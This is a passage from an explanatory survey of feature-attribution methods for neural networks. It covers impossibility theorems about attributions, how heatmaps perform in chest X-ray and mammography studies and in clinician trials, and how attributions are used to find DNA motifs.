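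Han and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing a method: if the network is a weighted sum, the explanation should return its weights. For continuous features, this favours plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. The other methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. In the investment example, the rule would accept the sensitivities and reject the contributions, although both are correct. The rule assumes the user wants to know about sensitivity. The framework also leaves out several methods, including Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation, so it can't explain why these disagree with the rest.

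### A theorem about guessing

Many people use contributions to answer questions about sensitivity, for example whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every method with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients:

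- **Complete**: the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where E[f(X)] is the average output over one or more baselines.
- **Linear**: if the network is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and at least some baselines lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition if the behaviour near the input is also made of straight-line pieces.

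Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a network shows near the input, such as rising or falling as income grows. The user decides by some rule that looks only at the attributions. Let p₀ be the rule's lowest probability of being right among all networks that rise, and p₁ the lowest among all that fall. The theorem states that

p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule has a better guarantee than a coin.

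The proof constructs two networks with the same attribution, one rising near the input and the other falling. For a sum of separate functions, the two properties together require the attribution of feature j to be fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]. Changing fⱼ far from the input, where the baselines are, can change the second term without affecting fⱼ near the input. Any behaviour near the input can therefore occur with any attribution. The rule treats the two networks identically, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

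One feature is enough to see this. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, so the attribution is f(1) − f(0):

| Function | Attribution | Output at 1 | Output at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(x, 1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The first three functions have the same attribution, but a small decrease in the input lowers the first output, raises the second and leaves the third unchanged. The last function behaves exactly like the first near the input but has an attribution of 0. So raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and changing a feature with an attribution of zero may still affect it.

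Each of these attributions is correct as a contribution, since it equals the exact difference between the output at 1 and the output at 0. The theorem sets a precise limit on what one can infer about sensitivity from contributions. It doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient correctly predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, it can fail too.

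As an example of the inference they warn against, they quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the outcome. The warning is reasonable, because a criterion's effects in different combinations with other criteria can cancel in the average. But the theorem doesn't quite fit this case, because it needs a feature with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it.

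### Eight datasets, and a more direct method

A guarantee has to hold for every network in the set, including the worst, but attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues first examine an average case, using functions of the form f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For the input 1 and suitable baselines, the attribution and the slope have different signs at least a quarter of the time. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.25a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

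They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five of the datasets were tables of measurements on subjects such as wine, credit applications and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. This gave them the correct answers to two questions: does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it, and is the output unusually sensitive to the feature?

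SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, though not reliably. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The results on tabular data are good evidence that the theorem matters for trained networks. But both questions concern small changes, which favours methods that measure only the effects of small changes, as Han and colleagues' results would lead us to expect. The version of LIME in these experiments is one of these methods, because it adds noise to the features instead of removing them. The results on images are weaker evidence about heatmaps, because each question concerned a single pixel. Users look at bright regions, and a method that is useless for single pixels could still be right about a region.

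Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first, then running the network to answer it. To find out whether a network uses a watermark on an X-ray, one can change the watermark's pixels at random many times and check whether the output ever changes noticeably. For a ten-pixel watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs detect a real effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This assumes that the network's output can't change faster than a known rate, and that the aim is to detect a 1% change in the output when the pixels change by 5%.

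The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this simple version is impractical for large regions. It also requires someone to already suspect the watermark. It seems more useful to raise such suspicions with heatmaps and then check them with direct queries.

### Rankings across equally good models

Another problem is that several networks can fit the data equally well while using different inputs. Suppose both lamps are always equally bright in the data. Then min(2x₁, 1) and min(2x₂, 1) make identical predictions on that data, though one uses only the first lamp and the other only the second. An attribution method can be right about each network and still rank the lamps in opposite orders.

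Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as their average absolute SHAP value, instead of attributions for a single prediction. They consider three properties of a ranking:

- **Faithful**: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's own attributions do.
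- **Stable**: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete**: it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness as the property that attributions add up.)

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. No ranking can then be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking has to place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every model. But one of the models ranks them the other way round, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model.

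The researchers checked the proof by computer in the language Lean, so the conclusion follows from the assumption. The check does not establish whether real training procedures satisfy that assumption. Caraker and colleagues argue that they do if the two features are interchangeable and training has no built-in preference for either, in which case each order should come up half the time. For neural networks, their argument also requires that training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant.

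Their experiments mostly used gradient-boosted decision trees. When two features had equal effects, about half of the pairs of retrained models ranked them in opposite orders. Unequal effects could make the order more stable, depending on how correlated the features were. When the effects differed by 0.2 (such as 1.1 and 0.9), no pairs of models disagreed at a correlation of 0.7, but 19% did at 0.8 and 50% at 0.95. The exact correlation at which rankings become unstable is uncertain, because the paper reports both 48% and 0% disagreement for the same difference at a correlation of 0.9. Of 77 public datasets surveyed, 68% had unstable rankings.

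The suggested remedy is to average the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and report features as tied if the average doesn't clearly separate them. This gives up completeness but keeps the ranking stable. However, the average reflects the data and the training procedure, and may not describe the one model in use. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender that must tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision. Retraining might change the stated reason from income to debt, which is a good reason not to treat it as a fact about the applicant's finances. But the decision came from one particular model, and a faithful explanation of it doesn't have to hold for models the lender never used.

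The two theorems therefore limit different inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a single network's attributions reveal how that network would respond to a change. Caraker and colleagues show that attributions can disagree between models even when they are perfectly accurate for each one.

### What extra knowledge helps

Neither theorem covers every case. If the network is a weighted sum, its attributions reveal its behaviour completely. If the features are uncorrelated, or training always produces the same model, the argument about rankings does not apply.

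Limits on the network's complexity can also help, but only if they are the right ones. Suppose we know that the slope never exceeds 1 in size. For one feature with baseline 0 and input 1, an attribution of 1 then means that the output rose steadily from baseline to input. But with an attribution of 0.5, the output could be either rising or falling at the input. So Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still holds if we assume only that the slope has some limit.

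Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study more generally which kinds of prior knowledge make an explanation useful. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some combination of outputs on other inputs that was still possible when the user knew only the prediction. This is a weak requirement, yet common methods fail it when the network could be any function of a very flexible kind:

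| What the user knows about the model | Explanation | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a gradient everywhere | Gradient | No |
| Its gradient is also continuous and limited in size | Gradient | No |
| Its gradient is limited in size and in how fast it changes | Gradient | Yes |
| It is a decision tree of any depth | SHAP | No |
| It is a decision tree of limited depth | SHAP | Yes |

The function x + 0.001·sin(1000x) shows why a limit on the gradient's size isn't enough. It never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope, 1 + cos(1000x), varies between 0 and 2. The slope at one point is therefore almost useless for predicting the output elsewhere. If the slope is 2 and can't change by more than 1 per unit of x, a step of 0.1 must change the output by between 0.195 and 0.205. ReLU networks have no such limit, because their slope can jump whenever a unit switches on or off. The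 dial's slope jumps when the total light reaches 1.

Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations is uninformative for flexible kinds of function, because one can adjust the function in a tiny area around each explained input and leave it unconstrained everywhere else.

These results concern what a user can conclude with certainty, so they include even contrived functions that training may hardly ever produce. Günther and colleagues leave open what a user could conclude with high probability, and their framework applies to tabular data, not images or text. They accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For medical or legal decisions, they want explanations to come with information about how simple or stable the model is. That seems sensible, although it is hard to provide for a large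 network.

Deliberate manipulation can also produce almost any heatmap while hardly changing the prediction.

### Reporting the choices behind a heatmap

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It builds on five choices that together define a method, although not every method involves all five. Each of them changed the result for the lamps in an earlier section:

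| Choice | What to report | Effect on the lamps' attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | Occlusion gives (0.5, 0) if an absent lamp is off, and (0, 0) if it takes the value that fits the other lamp |
| Reference | The baseline | Integrated Gradients gives (0.667, 0.333) with both lamps off as the baseline, and (0, 0) with both at full brightness |
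| Path | The route from the baseline to the input | A straight line gives (0.667, 0.333), and switching on the first lamp before the second gives (1, 0) |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count, and how much | LIME gives (0.75, 0.25) with equal weights, and (0.63, 0.13) if closer copies count more |
| Conservation rule | What the method passes back through the network, and how it divides it | LRP gives (0, 0) if biases keep their relevance, and (1, 0) if the relevance of each unit's bias is split equally among the unit's other inputs |

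With this information, a reader can reproduce a heatmap and see whether two conflicting heatmaps differ in their assumptions or in what they show about the network. But the five choices only describe how someone computed a heatmap, so a study also needs to state the question the heatmap is meant to answer. If it doesn't, Sarpong and Commey are right that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. Some questions do have a correct answer, such as whether a network's output changes when someone removes a watermark, and an attribution can suggest the wrong answer whichever axioms it satisfies.

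## Heatmaps in medical imaging

In medicine, researchers can check the answers to some questions about heatmaps, because radiologists can mark where a disease is and a diagnosis is usually either right or wrong. Studies have tested whether heatmaps locate disease, flag wrong predictions, reveal when a model relies on shortcuts, and help clinicians. Most of this work uses chest X-rays, which are available in large public collections.

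### Locating the disease

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The networks had learned to recognise ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, from labels that didn't give their locations. Two radiologists outlined each finding. As a human benchmark, three others drew their own outlines and marked the most representative point. A heatmap scored a hit if its peak fell inside the first pair's outline, and a radiologist scored one if their marked point did.

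Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121, a widely used convolutional network, generally did best. Its average hit rate was still 29% below the radiologists', and it did not do significantly better on any of the ten findings. When whole outlines were compared by intersection over union, Grad-CAM was 27% worse than the radiologists on average but beat them on two findings. Human outlines are an imprecise standard, however. Even for enlarged hearts, where the two groups of radiologists agreed best, the average overlap was only 0.72.

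Grad-CAM was worst at locating small, elongated and irregular findings. One likely reason is that its heatmap has only 14 by 14 cells, so on an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers a square roughly 140 pixels across.

A network can also recognise a finding well while its heatmap highlights another part of the image. For support devices, such as tubes and wires, the AUC was 0.969 but the hit rate was only 0.357. Saporta and colleagues point out that either the network or the heatmap method could be at fault, and a hit rate can't show which.

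Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison in November 2026 with networks trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On 520 findings from the Stanford images, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. The results also varied by hospital and finding. The DenseNet's heatmaps hit 96% of enlarged hearts in the NIH X-rays, but only 5% of pleural thickenings (a thickened lining around the lungs) in X-rays from Hanoi.

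The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because the heart is in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much of a heatmap's score comes from such regularities. Qiu drew a box around the brightest region of each heatmap, kept the size of the box and moved it to the image centre, to a random place or by a shift. A box counts as correct if at least a tenth of it lies inside the radiologist's box. By this lenient standard, a box in a fixed position found every enlarged heart. The table gives the share of correct boxes, averaged over findings:

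| Method and X-rays | Heatmap's own box | Best moved box |
|---|---|---|
| CAM, NIH | 0.490 | 0.392 |
| Grad-CAM, NIH | 0.547 | 0.406 |
| CAM, Stanford | 0.653 | 0.606 |
| Grad-CAM, Stanford | 0.598 | 0.606 |

With enlarged hearts excluded, CAM and Grad-CAM did better than the moved boxes on only two to four of seven findings in the NIH images, depending on the network and the measure of overlap. Radiologists did better than moved copies of their own boxes on four to seven findings in the Stanford images, so the test is not impossible.

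Qiu also made a map that shows how unusual each patch of an X-ray looks compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays, according to a network trained without disease labels. This map contains no information about the classifier. On a slightly stricter measure of overlap, it scored 0.504 on the NIH images, between CAM's 0.484 and Grad-CAM's 0.533. Multiplying it by a class map raised the score to 0.598. But of the three maps Qiu tested for faithfulness, the combined one agreed least with the effect of covering each patch. Qiu developed the combination on the same boxes used to score it, so the gain may be overstated. Even so, the results are good evidence that a map can locate disease well without explaining the prediction.

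Someone who only wants to locate a finding may not need a heatmap. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) told general-purpose models which finding a Stanford X-ray showed and asked them to pick the square of an 8-by-8 grid where it was most prominent. Over nine findings, GPT-5, an August 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced, was right 49.7% of the time. Random choice would score 11.9%. For comparison, the researchers quote 59.9% for Grad-CAM and 80.1% for radiologists from the study by Saporta and colleagues, which used slightly different scoring rules. GPT-5's answers don't explain any classifier's prediction.

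Evidence from mammography is thinner. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026) found 14 eligible studies. Five showed only that the explanations looked sensible, as with the brain scans of HIV patients discussed earlier, and none tested the effect on readers. In a benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues, three methods related to CAM had hit rates between 0.30 and 0.41, and did hardly better when the network's prediction was correct.

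A visible lesion isn't always the right target for a heatmap. Some networks predict whether a woman will develop breast cancer years later. Pesapane and colleagues describe work by Klanecek and colleagues in which attributions for cancers less than about a year away resembled those of a lesion detector. For cancers more than three years away, the attributions reflected general characteristics of the breast, such as density, so a low hit rate would not count against those heatmaps.

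### Warning of a wrong prediction

Saporta and colleagues found that heatmaps overlapped somewhat better with the disease when the network was more confident (rank correlation 0.285). A badly placed heatmap might therefore signal a wrong prediction. Such a warning would be most useful when a hospital adopts a network trained elsewhere. Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121, with its thresholds set on NIH images, detected 42% of cases of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford.

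They tested whether heatmaps could identify individual errors at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each about one finding in one X-ray. When a network flagged a finding as present, it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the network and the site.

To score a heatmap's plausibility automatically, Chapagai and colleagues used software to outline the chest region and computed

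E = (share of the attribution inside the region) / (share of the image the region covers).

If the region covers half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, E is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A uniform heatmap has an E of 1. For the DenseNet's Grad-CAM heatmaps, the median E was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags.

The next table gives the probability that a correct flag scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence is the distance between the network's output and the threshold for flagging a finding.

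| DenseNet-121, flagged findings | Heatmap's E | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

For the vision transformer, E scored between 0.52 and 0.54 at all three sites. LIME and SHAP heatmaps for the DenseNet also did better in Hanoi than at the NIH, so the difference isn't unique to Grad-CAM.

To test whether E, though a weak signal, adds new information, the researchers built an error detector from the network's confidence and its consistency between an X-ray and its mirror image, fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, and then added E. Adding E improved the detector's score by at most 0.005 for the transformer. For the DenseNet, the score changed by +0.002 at the NIH, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

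The detector got worse in Hanoi because the relation between heatmaps and errors reversed. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps (higher E) were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat a high E as evidence of an error. In Hanoi, a high E indicated a correct flag. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings flagged at each site, since E was close to chance at predicting errors for most findings taken separately. The NIH labels may also contribute, because software extracted them from written reports and some apparent false positives are probably real findings.

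Refitting the detector on labelled cases from Hanoi corrected the direction but gave no clear improvement for flagged findings. It helped a little with findings the networks had missed. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital would do better to use such cases to reset the thresholds and confidence scores.

In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half it was most confident in reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest E reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, keeping the half with the highest E increased the share of wrong flags from 63.6% to 64.8%.

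These results may arise partly because a confident false positive comes with a class activation map full of strong evidence, and here that evidence usually lay in the chest too. However, E is a crude measure. A heatmap for a collapsed lung gets the same score whether it highlights the collapsed lung or the healthy one, but a radiologist would notice the difference. The study is therefore strong evidence against one automatic check, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test what radiologists could detect by looking at the heatmaps.

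### Exposing shortcuts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed that the training data often combined positive images from one source with negative images from another, so a network could succeed by recognising the source. They trained networks on data combined in this way, using 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and more than 112,000 negative ones from the NIH.

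The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. But they also often highlighted the letters marking a patient's left or right side, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use these areas to assess COVID-19, so the researchers suspected that some of them were wrongly influencing the predictions.

DeGrave and colleagues needed other evidence to confirm the suspicion. The networks lost about half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs in ways radiologists would recognise as signs of disease, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

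The most direct evidence came from editing the images. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray moved the networks' prediction for each image towards the class its new marker came from, and did so more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an X-ray raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. This showed that the networks used the patient's position, which differed between the two sources. A heatmap that highlights the shoulders can suggest this explanation but can't rule out others.

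A network that relies on a shortcut can also do well when tested at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, at hospitals they weren't trained on. If these features are related to COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new one, a network can use them to predict the disease at either. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

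Some shortcuts have no specific location in an image for a heatmap to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later audit of COVID-19 X-ray collections, used networks trained to detect particular kinds of shortcut. If such a detector can tell a collection's positive images from its negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The audit found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

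A heatmap is unlikely to reveal a shortcut based on sharpness or contrast, because these are properties of the whole image, like the sepia tone that LIME can't attribute to any one segment. The detectors can recognise only certain shortcuts, so a collection with a clean result might still contain telltale markers or annotations. Heatmaps complement the detectors because nobody has to name the shortcut in advance.

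### Effects on clinicians' decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of AI models transparent so that clinicians can review it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study of whether heatmaps allow such a review, published by Jabbour and colleagues in JAMA in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. They judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%.

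Everyone then saw predictions from both reasonably accurate models and deliberately biased ones, such as a model that tended to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The table compares the results with those of a study of brain tumours, described below:

| Clinicians' accuracy | No AI | AI prediction | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
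| Respiratory failure, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain tumours | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The confidence intervals of the two gains overlap widely, so the extra 1.5 points may be due to chance. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but its confidence interval extends to 7 points, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible.

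The heatmaps for the biased models showed that something was wrong. For patients over 80, for example, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is irrelevant to pneumonia. But a clinician has to infer from the bright areas over the bones that the model has estimated the patient's age, and few seem to have done so. A clinician has only one patient's heatmap to work from, without the many heatmaps and the time for follow-up experiments that DeGrave and colleagues had.

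An earlier study of eye disease had more encouraging results. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, ophthalmologists who saw a model's predictions and Integrated Gradients heatmaps graded diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) more accurately than unassisted ophthalmologists or the model alone. Grading took longer at first but became faster with experience. But accuracy fell for patients without the disease, perhaps because a heatmap always has a brightest spot, even when there is nothing to find.

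*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a newer screening system that shows heatmaps only when it predicts disease, because the earlier study had found that they slow graders down. The system groups the highlighted pixels into clusters and draws circles around them on the image. The circles are less noisy than a heatmap, but they don't show how much each area contributed to the prediction.

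*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations; 37 of the studies used attributions. About two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the largest had 118 participants, so the review doesn't include the much larger JAMA study. Clinicians mostly liked the explanations. Trust improved in 73% of the studies that measured it, and clinical usefulness improved in 91% of those that measured it. But only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases where the AI was wrong, and just two of these had positive results.

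The more rigorous studies in the review found little benefit from heatmaps:

- Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on MRI scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a SmoothGrad heatmap brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain, and 31% of the changes that clinicians made after seeing the explanations were wrong.
- Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions. More detail, including maps of the tumour's location, lowered accuracy compared with the simplest version of the AI's advice.
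- Carlile and colleagues (2020) showed Grad-CAM heatmaps with COVID-19 predictions to 45 emergency physicians during routine work. The physicians did not change their diagnoses.

In the two studies in the table, most of the benefit came from the prediction itself, and the heatmap added at most about two points. Heatmaps also seem to do little to stop people from accepting bad advice. Ud Din and colleagues mention an experiment in which heatmaps did not reduce radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions, based on 2,760 decisions about mammograms by 92 radiologists. The researchers had drawn those heatmaps by hand, so a faulty attribution method can't explain the result. In another study, eye tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to heatmaps when the AI's advice was unsafe.

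According to the review, explanations that show similar cases, or images altered just enough to change the prediction, are more promising. They encourage clinicians to compare possibilities instead of looking at a highlighted area. The evidence is still weak. The 118 participants in the strongest study were more satisfied with altered images than with LIME or LRP heatmaps and trusted the altered images more, but they weren't medical experts. Two studies that found safety benefits had only 10 and 16 clinicians.

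### Networks built to be explainable

Rudin and others recommend designing a network so that its reasons are visible from the start. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, do this for chest X-rays. Their network divides an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 square patches and classifies each patch without seeing the others. The class score is the average of the patch scores:

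Z = (1/64) · Σᵢ zᵢ.

In MedicalPatchNet, each patch contributes exactly zᵢ/64 to the score for a finding, where zᵢ is the patch's own score. A negative value is evidence against the finding. CAM also divides the score exactly among its cells, but each cell can contain information from a large part of the X-ray, whereas zᵢ depends only on the pixels inside the patch.

Wienholt and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network that had the same basic design but saw the whole image. The first row covers the ten findings that radiologists had outlined, and the next three also include four further labels:

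| | MedicalPatchNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, ten findings | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| AUC, all 14 labels | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| Sensitivity, all 14 labels | 0.763 | 0.798 |
| Specificity, all 14 labels | 0.851 | 0.844 |
| Hit rate, ten findings | 0.485 | 0.376 (Grad-CAM) |

The loss of accuracy is small, but sensitivity is the share of real cases that a network detects, so a drop of 3.5 percentage points means 35 more missed cases per thousand real cases. The loss was clearest for pneumonia, where larger patches worked better. Other conditions may also require comparing distant parts of an image. Wienholt and colleagues mention pulmonary congestion, which often involves both an enlarged heart and changes in both lungs.

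MedicalPatchNet's advantage in hit rate may partly reflect a weak baseline. Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 reached a hit rate of 0.575 with plain Grad-CAM on X-rays from the same Stanford collection, although they covered fewer findings and averaged over cases instead of findings. When Wienholt and colleagues compared whole outlines for correctly detected findings, Grad-CAM did better than MedicalPatchNet, with an overlap of 0.227 against 0.168. A stronger argument for MedicalPatchNet is that its map shows each patch's exact contribution, wherever the peak lies.

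The map can help explain a wrong prediction. In one case, the network predicted a collapsed lung where there was none, and the map traced the path of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. Grad-CAM and two related methods also highlighted the tube when applied to the ordinary network, but less clearly.

The map shows which patch mattered but not which features inside it the network used. It also may not reveal a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as contrast, because this changes all the patches in much the same way. Finer maps take more computation. Getting one value per pixel requires shifting the image one pixel at a time and averaging the results, which takes 64² = 4,096 runs instead of one. Wienholt and colleagues expect clinicians to find these maps easier to understand than Grad-CAM's but haven't tested this with clinicians.

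## Use in scientific research

A radiologist checking a heatmap already knows roughly where the disease should be, but a scientist may train a network on data that nobody fully understands and study its attributions to learn which patterns it uses. An unexpected highlight is then the most interesting result because it could be a discovery. However, the heatmap would look the same if the network were relying on a shortcut, such as a spurious correlation in the data.

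Even a perfectly faithful attribution shows only what the network used. Suppose two DNA patterns, A and B, always occur together, and only A affects a gene. A network can predict the gene's activity equally well from B. The attribution would correctly highlight B, but a biologist who deleted B from a cell's DNA would see no change in the gene's activity. An attribution is therefore a hypothesis about cause, and testing it takes an experiment. Biologists can edit DNA and chemists can test a compound on bacteria, but climate scientists cannot warm part of the Pacific to test its effect on the weather.

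### Changing DNA one letter at a time

Much of the genome doesn't code for proteins but helps control when genes are active. Proteins called transcription factors bind there to short patterns of DNA letters called motifs, but a motif alone doesn't guarantee binding. The motif for Nanog, a transcription factor active in stem cells, is fairly common in the genome, but Nanog binds only some of the copies, according to *MEPP*, which introduces a tool for finding motifs that occur at particular distances from each other. A network trained to predict binding from the DNA sequence can learn what distinguishes the copies Nanog binds from the rest.

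The most direct way to explain a neural network that makes predictions from DNA sequences is in silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time and records how the output changes. DNA has four letters, A, C, G and T, so each position has three possible substitutions. A sequence of 1,000 letters takes 3,000 evaluations, plus one for the original.

In silico mutagenesis is a form of occlusion, but a substituted letter is a much better replacement than a grey square, because the altered sequence is still ordinary DNA. Redundancy is still a problem. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a sequence contains GATA at least once and 0 otherwise. In CGATAC, changing any of the four middle letters lowers the output to 0, and changing either C has no effect. In CGATACGATAC, no single substitution has any effect, because at least one copy of GATA always remains.

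Attribution methods such as DeepLIFT are faster because one backward pass scores every letter of the DNA sequence. The scores peak where the sequence contributes most to the network's prediction.

### From scores to motifs

A biologist can't read thousands of such rows one by one. TF-MoDISco, a program from the group that developed DeepLIFT, gathers the recurring patterns:

1. It cuts out short stretches with unusually high attributions, called seqlets.
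2. It aligns the seqlets and compares both their letters and their attributions.
3. It groups similar seqlets together.
4. It averages each group into a motif that gives the typical contribution of each letter at each position.

TF-MoDISco looks for recurring DNA patterns that affected the network's prediction. It can therefore leave out patterns that an ordinary motif search might find because they are common near binding sites, but that did not affect the prediction.

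BPNet, which Avsec and colleagues published in 2021, is the best-known network used in this way. It predicts how strongly a factor binds to DNA and at which letters. *Chromatin accessibility dynamics of neurogenic niche cells*, a study of stem cells in the brains of young and old mice, uses a version that takes 2,114 letters and predicts a profile over the middle 1,000. In silico mutagenesis of one input would take 6,342 evaluations.

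Avsec and colleagues trained BPNet on the binding of four factors in mouse embryonic stem cells. The attributions suggested that Nanog tends to bind sites spaced about ten letters apart, roughly one turn of the DNA helix. They also suggested that some factors help others bind without depending on them. To test this second idea, the researchers used CRISPR to change chosen letters in the DNA of living cells. Breaking a Sox2 motif reduced nearby Nanog binding, while breaking a Nanog motif had little effect on Sox2 binding.

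The CRISPR result is strong evidence of a causal effect, but only at the edited sites, because the researchers changed the cell's DNA and not just the network's input. The evidence for the spacing rule is correlational. *MEPP* measures correlations between motif positions and binding directly, and it found that Sox2 motifs near Nanog motifs also follow a pattern that repeats about every ten letters. This makes it unlikely that the pattern is an artifact of BPNet, though the evidence comes from the same type of cell.

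### Motifs that come from the measurement

A network can also learn patterns introduced by the way a laboratory made its measurements. *ChromBPNet* predicts chromatin accessibility, which is how exposed each stretch of DNA is to proteins. Laboratories measure it with enzymes that cut exposed DNA, but these enzymes cut some sequences more readily than others. A network trained on the raw data learns this bias along with the biology, and a faithful attribution would highlight both. ChromBPNet therefore uses a separate model to account for the enzyme's bias, so that researchers can interpret the rest of the signal.

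*ChromBPNet* reports 41 to 60 distinct motifs in each of five human cell lines. These include the motifs of transcription factors already known to matter in those cells, such as HNF4 in liver cells. Finding known motifs shows that the procedure works, but an unfamiliar motif from the same list could still be spurious.

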